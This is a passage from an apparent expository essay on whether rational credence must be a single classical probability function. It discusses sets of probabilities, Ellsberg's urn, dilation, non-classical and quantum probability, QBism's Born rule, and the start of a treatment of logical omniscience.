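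It can also be hard to say which single function would be neutral. In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, Bradley (2022) discusses Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 metres. If you spread your credence evenly over the possible lengths, you give 1/2 to the next cube having a side of 1 metre or less. The faces have areas of up to 4 square metres, and if you spread your credence evenly over the areas, you give the same claim 1/4. A set can contain both functions. A subjectivist like de Finetti would answer that any coherent credence is permissible, so you don't have to be neutral. That answer is consistent, but accepting it means giving up the idea that evidence, or the lack of it, should determine what you believe.

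Advocates of sets also appeal to logic. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) compares requiring a single probability function to requiring a rational person to either accept or reject every claim, which nobody thinks rationality demands. Critics can object that a credence of 0.5 already leaves a question open. But adding a penny to one of two bets with equal expected values always breaks the tie, whereas someone who is merely undecided between two bets may remain undecided after the penny is added.

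### Buying prices, selling prices and coherence

The lower probability of a claim is the highest price at which the agent will buy a unit bet on it, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which she will sell one. (Strictly, these prices are limits at which she may or may not trade.) The builder's lower and upper probabilities for A are 0.5 and 0.7. Selling a bet on A for 0.7 gains her 0.7 if A is false and loses her 0.3 if A is true, just as buying a bet on not-A for 0.3 would. So the upper probability of A is always 1 minus the lower probability of not-A.

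Walley's first requirement is that the agent avoid sure loss, meaning that no combination of trades she finds acceptable may lose money in every case. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, illustrates this with a game-show contestant, Jack, who will draw a ball from an urn. One prize pays him 10,000 euros for green, 5,000 for red and nothing for black. Another pays nothing for green, 5,000 for red and 9,000 for black. If Jack pays 5,000 for the first prize and 5,500 for the second, he spends 10,500 and can win at most 10,000.

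Coherence also requires the agent to have taken account of what her own prices imply. Suppose Jack will pay 5,000 for the first prize, but will pay only 4,000 for the second and won't sell it for less than 6,000. Nobody can now force a loss on him. But compare two trades:

| Trade | Green | Red | Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy the first prize for 5,000 | +5,000 | 0 | −5,000 |
| Sell the second prize for 5,000 | +5,000 | 0 | −4,000 |

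Whatever he draws, selling the second prize for 5,000 is at least as good as the purchase. Since he finds the purchase acceptable, he should accept the sale too, so his selling price of 6,000 is too high. Natural extension, a procedure in Walley's theory, corrects such prices by working out the least that the agent's other commitments imply. Here it lowers the selling price to 5,000.

The builder has a similar problem. Suppose she still has exact credences of 0.5 in the steel arriving, 0.8 in A if it does and 0.6 in A if it doesn't. If she buys a bet on A in pieces, she will pay 0.7 in total, so her buying price of 0.5 for the whole bet is incoherent. She could keep that price if her conditional credences were less exact. They might range, for example, from 0.6 to 0.8 if the steel arrives and from 0.4 to 0.6 if it doesn't. Averaging these with equal weights gives a lowest credence in A of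 0.5 and a highest of 0.7.

This way of repairing her prices works in general. An agent avoids sure loss if and only if there is at least one probability function on which none of her buying prices is above the bet's expected value and none of her selling prices is below it. Her prices are coherent if and only if, for some set of probability functions, her buying price for each bet is its lowest expected value across the set and her selling price is its highest. Nobody can then make a Dutch book against her, for the same reason as in the classical case. Each trade she accepts has an expected value of at least zero according to every function in the set.

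The Dutch book argument therefore supports a single probability function only for an agent who will always take one side of a bet or the other, and advocates of sets see no reason why she should.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg published the best-known case for sets in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, and someone will draw one ball. You first choose between a bet that pays 1 if the ball is red and a bet that pays 1 if it is black. Many people choose red. You then choose between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow". Many of the same people choose "black or yellow", which they know has a 2/3 chance of winning.

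No single credence function fits both choices if the person maximises expected value. Choosing red over black requires P(red) > P(black). Choosing "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so P(black) > P(red). (Within each choice the two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so the pattern also conflicts with Savage's axiom P2.)

Now suppose that the agent's set contains every function that gives red 1/3 and black anything from 0 to 2/3. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a rule that such an agent could use. She works out the expected utility of each act under every function in her set, takes the lowest figure, and chooses the act whose lowest figure is highest. Economists call this the maxmin rule, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents without a single prior, also builds on it. For the urn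 it gives:

| Bet pays on | Expected value | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent chooses red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second, as many people do. She does not need to be completely ignorant about the black balls. If her credence in black ranges only from 0.3 to 0.4, the worst cases are 0.3 for black and 0.6 for "red or yellow", which are still below 1/3 and 2/3.

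The urn example supports Levi's side of the argument about introspection. Katie Steele has pointed out that if people had an exact credence in black and merely couldn't report it, a single probability function would fit their choices, and none does. But Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest a possible classical explanation, that people treat the bets like an offer from a stranger who may have rigged the odds. Someone who suspects this might expect few black balls when she considers betting on black and many when she considers betting against it, and so use a different exact credence each time. This pattern of choices is also far from universal, and some experiments have found it less often than economists generally assume.

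The maxmin rule can be extremely cautious. An agent who follows it and whose credence in heads covers everything from 0 to 1 won't pay even a penny for a bet that pays a pound on heads. Levi proposed a more permissive rule, on which an agent may choose any option that is best according to at least one function in her set. This rule allows the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn without requiring them. So we can represent belief with sets of probabilities without accepting maxmin as the rule for choice.

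### What happens to the law of total probability

Although every function in the set obeys the law of total probability, the lower probabilities obey only an inequality. Writing L for lower probability,

L(A) ≥ L(B) × L(A given B) + L(not-B) × L(A given not-B).

Here L(A given B) is the lowest conditional credence in A given B across the set, assuming that every function gives B a positive probability. The inequality holds because each function's credence in A is the sum of two products, and each factor is at least its lower bound.

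The two sides of the inequality can differ widely. Suppose the builder keeps her conditional credences of 0.8 and 0.6, but her credence in the steel arriving ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. Her lowest credence in A is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66. The right-hand side is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.42, because it combines the lowest credence in B with the lowest credence in not-B, though no single function in her set assigns both.

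An agent who stores only upper and lower probabilities therefore loses information. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, gives the example of a football fan who thinks that her team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. In the probability functions that fit these judgements, the probability of a win ranges from 1/3 to 1/2, a draw from 1/4 to 1/2 and a loss from 0 to 1/3. But a function that gives a win 1/3, a draw 1/2 and a loss 1/6 also lies within those ranges, and it makes a draw more likely than a win, contrary to her judgement. If the fan learns that her team did not lose, her lower probability for a win should be 1/2, but someone who had kept only the ranges would get 2/5.

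### Dilation

On the classical view, an agent's credence in a claim must lie between her lowest and highest conditional credences in it, whatever partition she uses. For a set of probabilities, the law of total probability guarantees only that the claim's lower probability is at least as high as the lowest of its conditional lower probabilities. It can be higher than all of them.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. Let H be the claim that it lands heads, and let A be an independent claim whose probability a could be anything between 0 and 1. You then learn whether "H if and only if A" is true. Call this claim E. It is true if H and A are both true, which has probability a/2, or both false, which has probability (1 − a)/2. These sum to 1/2 whatever a is. By the ratio formula,

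- P(H given E) = (a/2) / (1/2) = a
- P(H given not-E) = ((1 − a)/2) / (1/2) = 1 − a.

Your credence in heads was exactly 1/2. Since a could be anything from 0 to 1, your credence now covers that whole range. It would have widened in the same way if you had learned the opposite, and this effect is called dilation.

The philosopher Roger White turned dilation into an objection in 2010. Someone writes a claim you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, with the true one on the heads side, and paints over the coin so you can't see which side is heads. The coin lands with the claim facing up. White thinks this gives you no evidence about whether the coin landed heads. He also argues that dilation violates Reflection. You know in advance that your credence in heads will soon cover the whole range, so Reflection requires it to do so already.

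The reply to White's first point is that the news is irrelevant only if a is 1/2. If you were nearly certain that the claim was true, seeing it face up would be excellent evidence of heads, and if you were nearly certain that it was false, excellent evidence of tails. Someone who knows nothing about the claim can't rule out either. Each function in the set also satisfies Reflection. For example, the function with a = 0.9 moves to 0.9 if E is true and to 0.1 if E is false, and the average is 1/2. The range is the same in both cases, but individual functions end up in different places within it, so the agent's two possible belief states differ.

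A medical example from Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, makes dilation seem less strange. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, enter a trial in which a random draw gives one of them treatment I and the other treatment II. By symmetry, Oreta has a 1/2 chance of improving more. Once you know who received which treatment, her chance depends on which treatment is better for whom, and you may have no idea. Dilation seems reasonable here, though Gong and Meng call it puzzling, because the 1/2 came from the random draw and you now know its result. Someone with a single credence would still say 1/2, but with less justification, since the draw no longer supports that number.

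Dilation is still a problem for defenders of sets of probabilities. An agent's range widens even though she has learned something, so its width can't simply measure how little evidence she has. Dilation can also make an agent who uses the maxmin rule prefer not to receive free information, a problem that arises when she faces a sequence of choices.

### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational credences must be sharp, meaning exact. Suppose you will be offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both gains 5 however the coin lands. But if your credence in heads covers the whole range from 0 to 1, the expected value of each bet runs from −10 to 15, so it seems permissible to refuse both. An agent with a single credence who maximises expected value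 never refuses both, because the two expected values sum to 5, so at least one must be positive.

Elga claimed that no decision rule for sets of probabilities could forbid refusing both bets. Jake Chandler, and separately Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, pointed out a kind of rule that does, and Elga accepted this in an erratum. An agent who uses the maxmin rule will also take both bets if she knows that both offers are coming and looks ahead. Once she has taken the first bet, she will take the second, because that guarantees her 5 and refusing it could leave her with a loss of 10. If she refuses the first, she will refuse the second too and get nothing.

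Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend rules that merely permit refusing both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, if Elga's argument worked, it would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong. These replies defeat the claim that sets of probabilities are irrational in themselves. But an agent who considers each offer alone will still turn down money that she would accept if offered both bets together. This resembles Ramsey's complaint that an incoherent person's choices depend on how the options are presented.

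The accuracy argument is also hard to extend to sets of probabilities. In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed that an accuracy measure can't be strictly proper if it gives each set a single numerical score. Defenders of sets have proposed weaker conditions on the measure, but they have not yet agreed on a counterpart to the classical theorem.

### Belief inertia and other ways to update

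An agent who starts with no opinion may be unable to acquire one. Suppose exactly one of two hypotheses is true, and your credence in the first covers everything from 0 to 1. You then see evidence that has a probability of 0.9 if the first hypothesis is true and 0.1 if the second is. A function that began with credence h in the first hypothesis moves to

0.9h / (0.9h + 0.1(1 − h)).

This update raises 0.5 to 0.9, but it raises 0.1 only to 0.5 and 0.01 only to about 0.08. Every number from 0 to 1 is the result of updating some starting value, so your credence still covers the whole range. More evidence of the same kind won't change this. Philosophers call the problem belief inertia, and Levi was discussing it by 1980.

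Walley was untroubled because he thought that complete ignorance was too trivial a state to be much use in practice and that an agent could begin with a set nearly as wide. If your credence in the first hypothesis ranges from 0.01 to 0.99, five independent pieces of this evidence raise the lower end above 0.998. Susanna Rinard goes further and denies that complete ignorance is ever a legitimate state of belief. But both replies require someone to choose a lower limit such as 0.01, and the case for sets began with a complaint about numbers that the evidence doesn't justify.

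Bradley argues that belief inertia doesn't affect a large class of imprecise credences. He describes a family of credence functions for coin tosses that shows how an agent might avoid it. Each function has a starting credence g in heads and a number λ that determines how slowly the credence changes with evidence. After k heads in n tosses, the credence in heads on the next toss is (gλ + k) / (λ + n). Suppose an agent's set contains a function for every g between 0 and 1, with λ fixed at 2. She begins with no view about the next toss, but after 70 heads in 100 tosses her credence runs only from 70/102 to 72/102, or about 0.69 to 0.71. However, if the set contains functions with arbitrarily large values of λ, some of them will hardly have moved and the inertia returns. An agent can therefore start out ignorant about the coin and still learn, provided she sets an upper limit on λ.

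Another response is to change how the agent updates. Under a rule called Alpha Cut, she first discards any function that gave the evidence a much lower probability than the best function in her set did, and then conditionalizes the rest. The result depends heavily on the threshold for discarding. In the example with two hypotheses, the best function gave the evidence a probability of 0.9. If she discards every function that gave it less than half of that, only starting credences of about 0.44 or more survive, and her new credence runs from 0.875 to 1. If she discards only functions that gave it less than a tenth of 0.9, all of them survive and she learns nothing.

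In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) compare Alpha Cut with the usual rule for sets and with an approach called Calibration. They judge the approaches by how well they represent missing information, whether they avoid sure losses at one time and over time, and how well they do in practice. They find that Alpha Cut has problems on all three counts and that anyone willing to accept its drawbacks should prefer Calibration.

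The practical test uses simulated players who bet on a coin of unknown bias. In each game, a player sees four new tosses and then bets on heads, bets on tails or abstains. Each test lasts 1,000 games with one coin, whose chance of heads is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. In the studies that Peden and colleagues review, no player has done better than "Stan", who has a single probability function that starts by treating every bias as equally likely. Stan beat the players who used sets with the usual rule and did at least as well as those who used Calibration. This is awkward for advocates of sets, because the players start out knowing nothing about the bias, which is when sets are supposed to help. But the five biases are spread evenly around 0.5, which suits Stan's starting point, and a player who sees thousands of tosses of one coin soon has plenty of evidence. The simulations don't test one-off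 questions such as the temperature in 2080, where the case for sets is more persuasive.

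## The case for quantum and other non-classical probability

The betting and accuracy arguments both start from a list of ways the world could be, with every claim either true or false in each. Some philosophers think this list is wrong for vague claims, and some physicists think it is wrong for the outcomes of measurements that nobody performs. If they are right, the same arguments support different credences. In this section, coherence still means avoiding a sure loss or needless inaccuracy, but the list of possibilities need not be classical.

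### Changing the list of possibilities

The averaging in the geometric picture of the accuracy argument also works if the possible worlds have coordinates other than 0 and 1. Paris (2001), in *A note on the Dutch Book method*, proved the betting theorem in a general form and applied it to several non-classical logics, including intuitionistic logic and paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Robert Williams generalised Joyce's accuracy argument in the same way. *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics* (2012) concludes that a rational agent's credences are weighted averages of truth-value assignments, whatever those assignments are. *Nonclassical probability and convex hulls* (2016) explains that these averages are exactly the classical probability functions when the truth values are classical.

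Let A be "the wall is red", said of a wall that may be on the border between red and orange. In Jan Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic, A has the value 1/2 if the wall is a borderline case. The value of "not-A" is 1 minus the value of A, "or" takes the higher of two values and "and" takes the lower, so "A or not-A" is only half true of a borderline wall. A bookmaker then needs to know what to pay on a half-true claim. Milne (2009), in *Betting on Fuzzy and Many-valued Propositions*, asks for bets that take intermediate values into account, and the simplest kind pays 1/2 when the claim is half true.

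An agent gives a weight of 0.4 to the wall being clearly red, 0.4 to its being borderline and 0.2 to its being clearly not red. The claim that the wall is red, A, has truth values of 1, 1/2 and 0 in these cases, so her credence in A is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.4 for "not-A", 0.8 for "A or not-A" and 0.2 for "A and not-A". A classical bookmaker would buy a bet on "A or not-A" from her for 0.8, expecting to collect 1. But if the wall is borderline, he collects 0.5 and loses 0.3.

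A form of additivity still holds. Milne points out that in this logic and several others, the values of "A and B" and "A or B" always add up to the same total as the values of A and B. Here, 0.2 + 0.8 = 0.4 + 0.6. But the law of total probability fails in its usual form. If the builder is certain that "the job finishes on time" (A) and "the steel arrives this week" (B) will both be half true, because half the building will be ready and half the steel will come, then her credences in "A and B" and "A and not-B" are both 1/2. These sum to 1, but her credence in A is only 1/2. The law fails because B and not-B are both half true, so they overlap and are not a partition.

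She can still use the law of total probability, with a different list of cases. The credence of 0.6 that the wall is red was a weighted average over three conditions of the wall, exactly one of which must hold, and the weights were ordinary probabilities.

The choice of truth values does not settle the matter by itself, because we also need to know how much credence a fully informed agent would give to a borderline claim. Someone might say that it is neither true nor false and deserves no credence at all. Supervaluationists say that a claim is true if it comes out true on every acceptable way of making "red" precise. For them "A or not-A" is true of a borderline wall, although neither half of it is. With the same weights as before, the three views give different credences:

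| View of the borderline case | A | not-A | A or not-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half true | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Neither true nor false, and deserves no credence | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Supervaluationist | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

In the last row, additivity fails in the same way as for lower probabilities. So an agent can accept "A or not-A" as a logical truth and still have non-classical credences. Williams, in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, adds that supervaluationists lose some classical rules of inference once their language has a word for "definitely".

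In *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, Weatherson (2001) defines a class of probability functions for each logic. On his broad view of Bayesianism, rational credences are those in the class for the relevant logic. "B or not-B" is not a theorem of intuitionistic logic, so a mathematician who uses that logic could have little credence in an unproved conjecture and little in its negation. Her credence in A can be higher than the sum of her credences in "A and B" and "A and not-B", but not lower.

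These results depend on a choice of logic, which a Dutch book cannot settle. *Nonclassical probability, convex hulls, and Dutch books* separates the logical task of finding axioms for the weighted averages from the task of showing that rationality requires an agent to satisfy those axioms. Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, makes progress on the second task for several logics in which an ideal credence is always 0 or 1. He shows that if an agent's credences avoid accuracy domination, a standard transformation turns them into a probability function, possibly a non-classical one.

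This gives the builder little reason to abandon classical probability. Her contract can specify how many tonnes of steel count as a delivery, and then the claim is either true or false.

### Quantum probability without the physics

In quantum probability, an arrow of length 1 represents the agent's state of belief, and each claim corresponds to a subspace, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat region through the arrow's starting point. The probability of a claim is the squared length of the arrow's perpendicular projection onto the claim's subspace.

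A two-dimensional example shows how this works. B is a horizontal line through the origin and not-B is a vertical one, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared lengths of the two shadows sum to 1. A is a slanted line through the origin, and not-A is at a right angle to it. "And" corresponds to the overlap of two subspaces, and "or" to the smallest subspace that contains both. So "B or not-B" is the whole plane, and "A and (B or not-B)" is just A. But A meets B and not-B only at the origin, which has no length. "(A and B) or (A and not-B)" is therefore impossible even though A is not, and the first line in the derivation of the law of total probability fails.

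In this model, an agent cannot answer A and B together. Answering B turns the arrow onto the line for B or the line for not-B. The probability of A given B is the probability of answering yes to A after answering yes to B.

Suppose the arrow points up and to the right at 45 degrees, and the line for A has the same slope. Then P(A) = 1. P(B) is 1/2, and the probability of A is 1/2 after either answer to B. The classical sum is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. This is the correct probability of A if the person is asked B first, but if they are asked only A, it is 1.

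The general formula adds a third term, called interference, to the classical sum:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not-B) × P(A given not-B) + 2c × √[P(B) × P(A given B) × P(not-B) × P(A given not-B)].

The arrow is the sum of a part along B and a part along not-B, and each part casts a shadow on A. Squaring the sum of the shadows gives the two squares in the classical sum plus a cross term, which is the extra term. The number c is the cosine of the angle between the two shadows, so it lies between −1 and 1. In the example, the shadows point the same way, so c is 1 and the interference is 2 × √(1/16) = 1/2, which brings the total to 1. If A sloped the other way, the shadows would cancel and P(A) would be 0.

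The builder's credences were 0.5 in the steel arriving, 0.8 in A if it does and 0.6 in A if it doesn't, so the classical sum is 0.7. The probabilities of A and not-A must sum to 1, so their interference terms must cancel. This limits the interference to 2 × √(0.1 × 0.2), or about 0.28, in either direction, where 0.1 and 0.2 are the two products for not-A. Under quantum probability, P(A) can therefore be anything from about 0.42 to 0.98. That range includes 0.55, which is impossible for a classical agent with these conditional credences, but not 0.3.

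So far we have only a calculus for what the builder may believe if her beliefs are an arrow and her claims are subspaces. It gives her no reason to think that they are.

### The Born rule as an extra norm

The Born rule gives the probabilities of measurement outcomes from a physical system's quantum state. The physicists Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack are among the founders of QBism, an interpretation on which a quantum state expresses an agent's credences about future measurements and does not describe the system itself. QBists hold that an agent's credences should follow the Born rule as well as avoid a Dutch book. DeBrota, Fuchs and colleagues (2020) set out to prove that the Born rule is such a norm in *Born's rule as a quantum extension of Bayesian coherence*.

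They consider an agent, Alice, who compares two experiments. In the two-stage experiment, a system passes through a reference device, which shows an outcome i, and then through a second device, which shows an outcome j. In the direct experiment, the system goes straight to the second device. Alice has the following credences:

- p(i) is her credence that the reference device would show i, if she used it.
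- r(j|i) is her credence that the second device would show j, given that the reference device had shown i.
- q(j) is her credence that the second device will show j in the direct experiment.

The law of total probability applies to the two-stage experiment, so her credence in j there must be the sum of p(i) × r(j|i) over all values of i. For the direct experiment, the QBist form of the Born rule is

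q(j) = Σ_i [(d+1)p(i) − 1/d] r(j|i).

Here d is the dimension of the system, the largest number of states that a single measurement can distinguish with certainty. For a qubit, the simplest quantum system, d is 2. The sum runs over the d² outcomes of the reference measurement.

The formula requires an informationally complete reference measurement, meaning that Alice's credences about its outcomes fix her quantum state and so her credences about every other measurement. The measurement must also be symmetric. If she repeats it immediately, she should get the same outcome again with probability 1/d and each of the others with probability 1/(d(d+1)). When DeBrota and colleagues wrote, physicists had found exact measurements of this kind in over 100 dimensions and precise numerical approximations in nearly 100 more, but had not proved that one exists in every dimension. For the qubit, however,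 one with four outcomes is known.

Suppose Alice's credences about a qubit are p = (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6). She would have these credences if the qubit had just come out of the reference device with outcome 1. Let the second device give a yes or a no, with r = (1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for yes. Then

- classical sum: 1/2 × 1 + 3 × (1/6 × 1/3) = 2/3
- quantum rule: the weight on outcome 1 is 3 × 1/2 − 1/2 = 1, and the weight on each of the others is 3 × 1/6 − 1/2 = 0, so q = 1 × 1 = 1.

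In the direct experiment, the second device checks whether the qubit is still in the state the reference device left it in, and Alice is certain that it is. The two-stage experiment uses the reference device again before this check, which would probably change the state, so her credence in yes is lower.

The weights always sum to 1, but some can be negative. With p = (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the same r, the weights are −1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2. The quantum rule gives q = −1/2 + 3 × (1/2 × 1/3) = 0, while the classical sum is 1/3. All four conditional credences are at least 1/3, so no average of them could be 0.

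Even so, Alice does not break the law of total probability. Her p and r concern an experiment that includes the reference measurement, and there her credence in yes is 2/3, as the law requires. Her q concerns an experiment without that measurement, where none of the four reference outcomes occurs, so they do not form a partition. A bookmaker who had sold her called-off bets on them would have to refund every one. To set q equal to the classical sum, she would have to assume that using the reference device makes no difference to the second result, and this physical assumption does not follow from Dutch-book coherence.

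DeBrota and colleagues derive the quantum rule from four assumptions:

1. Some reference device exists for which q depends only on p and r.
2. Alice counts a set of credences p as physically possible unless it breaks certain limits on how alike or different two states can be.
3. The possible credences include as large a ball around the uniform distribution as geometry allows.
4. A reference device needs at least d² outcomes, where a classical one would need only d.

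The derivation begins with additivity. If Alice treats two outcomes of the second device as one, her credence in the combined outcome must be the sum of her credences in each. Therefore, q depends linearly on r. If the second device is a copy of the reference device, q must equal p. This fixes the rule once we know how the device behaves when she uses it twice, which the last three assumptions determine. The first three assumptions are compatible with classical systems, so the fourth makes the rule distinctively quantum.

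They complete the argument with a Dutch book. Alice announces p and r and says that she accepts the Born rule. Before she calculates q, the bookmaker works it out and offers to buy a ticket from her that pays 1 if she announces that value. She sells it for less than 1, does the calculation, announces the value and has to pay 1.

This Dutch book is weak because the loser is an agent who follows the Born rule but was unsure of the result of her own calculation. If she had refused to use the rule and announced some other q, she would have kept the price of the ticket. The bookmaker could exploit anyone who has not yet finished a sum in the same way. The derivation itself is a better argument, because it shows that Alice contradicts herself if she accepts the four assumptions and rejects the rule. It does not show that someone who rejects one of the assumptions contradicts herself by rejecting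 the rule.

DeBrota and Love (2021), in *Quantum and Classical Bayesian Agents*, express the same idea but treat classical and quantum agents alike. For both, they call the link between a reference measurement and any other measurement a "physical postulate". The classical postulate has the same form as the law of total probability, and the quantum one comes from the Born rule. On this account, both agents are coherent but disagree about physics.

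### Quantum theory without non-classical credences

Other approaches to quantum theory put the unusual probabilities elsewhere. Meehan and Steeger, in *An accuracy-based approach to quantum conditionalization*, assume that a system has a true quantum state, which an agent tries to estimate. They prove that, for finite-dimensional systems, an estimate avoids accuracy domination if and only if it is a weighted average of possible states, where the weights are ordinary probabilities. The result holds for a family of accuracy measures that includes a quantum version of the Brier score. They note that philosophers disagree about whether quantum theory needs non-classical probability at all, given a suitable account of what happens in a measurement.

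*A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* builds the Born rule into utilities. It treats a measurement as an act whose value to the agent depends on the unknown quantum state, and uses the rule to calculate that value for each state. The agent's credences about the state can then be a single classical probability function or a set of them. A physicist can therefore use quantum theory without having non-classical credences.

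Steeger found an odd consequence of treating quantum states as things to estimate. In a system of infinite dimension, an outcome can have a chance above zero in every possible wavefunction (the mathematical description of the system's true state), but an arbitrarily small chance in some of them. He shows that there is a quantum state, in a generalised sense, that gives an estimate of exactly zero for this chance. Suppose a bet pays an amount equal to the true chance. An agent with this estimate values the bet at nothing, so she will sell it for nothing and is then certain to lose money. But her estimate is not dominated in accuracy, because any positive estimate would be further from the truth if the chance were small enough. An estimate of 0.01, for example, would be further from the truth if the chance were 0.001.

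The two standards disagree only because the sure loss can be as small as you like. In his later work, de Finetti asked only that an agent avoid losses guaranteed to exceed some fixed amount, and this weaker betting standard always agrees with the accuracy one. Steeger also proves that the original standards agree for quantum systems of finite dimension, so the problem never arises for a qubit. It does arise outside quantum theory. Someone who knows that a number is 1, 1/2, 1/3 or some later member of that series, and estimates it as zero, faces the same kind of sure loss. Steeger prefers the accuracy standard for estimates of chances, partly because we often cannot find out the true chance and so could not settle the bet.

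### Quantum probability for minds

The psychologists Emmanuel Pothos and Jerome Busemeyer, with several colleagues, use quantum probability to model human judgement. They have used the Dutch book argument to defend the view that a person who reasons this way can be rational. They treat quantum probability as a collection of classical probability functions, one for each context, and asking a different question can change the context. The person's betting prices obey the classical rules within each context, so no bookmaker can exploit her there.

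Blutner and beim Graben report related arguments from Busemeyer and Peter Bruza that people often have no definite opinion before someone asks for it, and that forming one creates the context for the next judgement. If so, no single probability function covers all of a person's judgements. These arguments don't require quantum physics in the brain. Beim Graben's earlier work suggests that even a classical neural network can seem to have properties that cannot be settled together, if the available measurements are too coarse to distinguish some of its states.

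But bets made in one context remain binding in the next. Suppose the builder's price for a bet on A is 0.55 when nobody has mentioned the steel, and a bookmaker buys the bet from her at that price. He then brings up the steel, which changes the context, and she gives her usual prices for B and for the two called-off bets. He sells her both called-off bets and the same small bet on B as in the original Dutch book. She will lose 0.15 whether or not the steel arrives and whether or not the job finishes on time. Her prices were coherent in each context, but she still loses because the same facts settle all the bets. Alice is safe from such a scheme because the bets on the reference measurement are void when she does not carry it out.

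A defender could reply that the relevant events are the builder's own answers. Whether she would say "yes, we'll finish on time" may depend on whether someone has just asked her about the steel, in which case asking her is like measuring a qubit. This is a fair defense of non-classical credences about what she will say, but not about the building. A classical theorist can also describe the effect by treating "she says yes when asked first" and "she says yes after a question about steel" as two different claims. Unlike the quantum model, that description does not predict how the two probabilities are related. How well the quantum model's predictions fit people's choices is a separate, empirical question.

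Another worry, which Blutner and beim Graben concede, is that quantum models introduce parameters that researchers can fit to the data without explaining them. The number c in the interference term, for example, can be positive in one experiment and negative in the next. They try to solve this problem by arguing that a mind has several perspectives, each of which obeys classical logic, but lacks the capacity to combine them all into one. The claims then form a structure like that of subspaces, they argue, and quantum probability follows as a "(virtual) conceptual necessity".

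Limited capacity may well explain why people do not have a single probability function, but they might still be better off with one. The same difficulty applies to the neural network. Its underlying states are classical, so an observer who could distinguish all of them would not need quantum probability.

### When would these rules apply to ordinary events?

In one ordinary situation, the builder should have a credence of 0.55 that she will finish on time. Suppose she may or may not find out today whether the steel is coming. If she learns that it is, she can book the right crew, and her credence would be 0.8. If she learns that it isn't, she can rearrange the work, and her credence would be 0.6. If she hears nothing, she can't plan, and her credence would be only 0.55. The average of 0.8 and 0.6 is the right credence only if she will find out today, just as the classical sum was right for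 Alice's two-stage experiment.

But the builder's situation differs from Alice's, because the steel is either coming or not even when the builder hears nothing. So she can also have a credence in finishing on time for each of those cases, say 0.7 if the steel is coming and 0.4 if it isn't, and their average is 0.55. Classical probability handles her situation once she includes a claim about whether she finds out. It handles a guessing game that DeBrota and Love describe in the same way. In the game, Bob picks one of three coloured dice and rolls it, and he has to pick one whether or not Alice sees which.

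The QBist rule would apply to the builder only if an unasked question had no answer, rather than one nobody knows. Her credences about a reference question would also have to determine her credence in every other claim through the same formula. And her credence in any answer to the reference question could never exceed 1/2, because no outcome of a qubit's reference measurement can have a higher probability. Builders are often surer than that about steel. If we ignore this limit and let p = (1, 0, 0, 0) and r = (1, 0, 0, 0), the rule gives a credence of 2.5.

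Physicists have experimental evidence that some systems meet these conditions. Nobody has comparable evidence about deliveries, elections or the weather, so an agent thinking about them has no reason to replace the law of total probability with the quantum rule. She may still lack the time or memory to apply the classical law to everything she believes.

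## The case for weaker coherence in reasoners with limited computation

Classical coherence requires an agent to have credence 1 in every theorem of logic and mathematics, even those nobody has proved. This requirement is called logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates it with the 87,653rd digit of pi. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because anything implies a mathematical truth. A coherent agent can't be less confident of a claim than of something that implies it, so she must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

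She could compute the digit with enough time, but no amount of time would make her coherent about arithmetic as a whole. She would need credence 1 in every provable sentence and 0 in every refutable one, and by a standard result in logic, no computer program can separate all the provable sentences from all the refutable ones. Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookmaker who knows a logical fact can make a Dutch book against anyone who doesn't know it. In this section, coherence means avoiding losses that someone with limited knowledge or computing power could find.

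### Hacking's proposal

*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012; first published in 1967) starts with a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply with the classical theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking proposed that her credences need to fit only the logical facts she knows. She must be certain of a logical truth if she knows it is one, but otherwise she may doubt it.

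This again changes the list of possibilities, because a case counts as possible for an agent until she knows that it isn't. Before she computes the digit, all ten values count as possible for her, although nine are logically impossible. A credence of 0.1 in each value doesn't commit her to a loss in all ten cases, so she is coherent by Hacking's standard. Robert Williams later made the same change to the accuracy argument.

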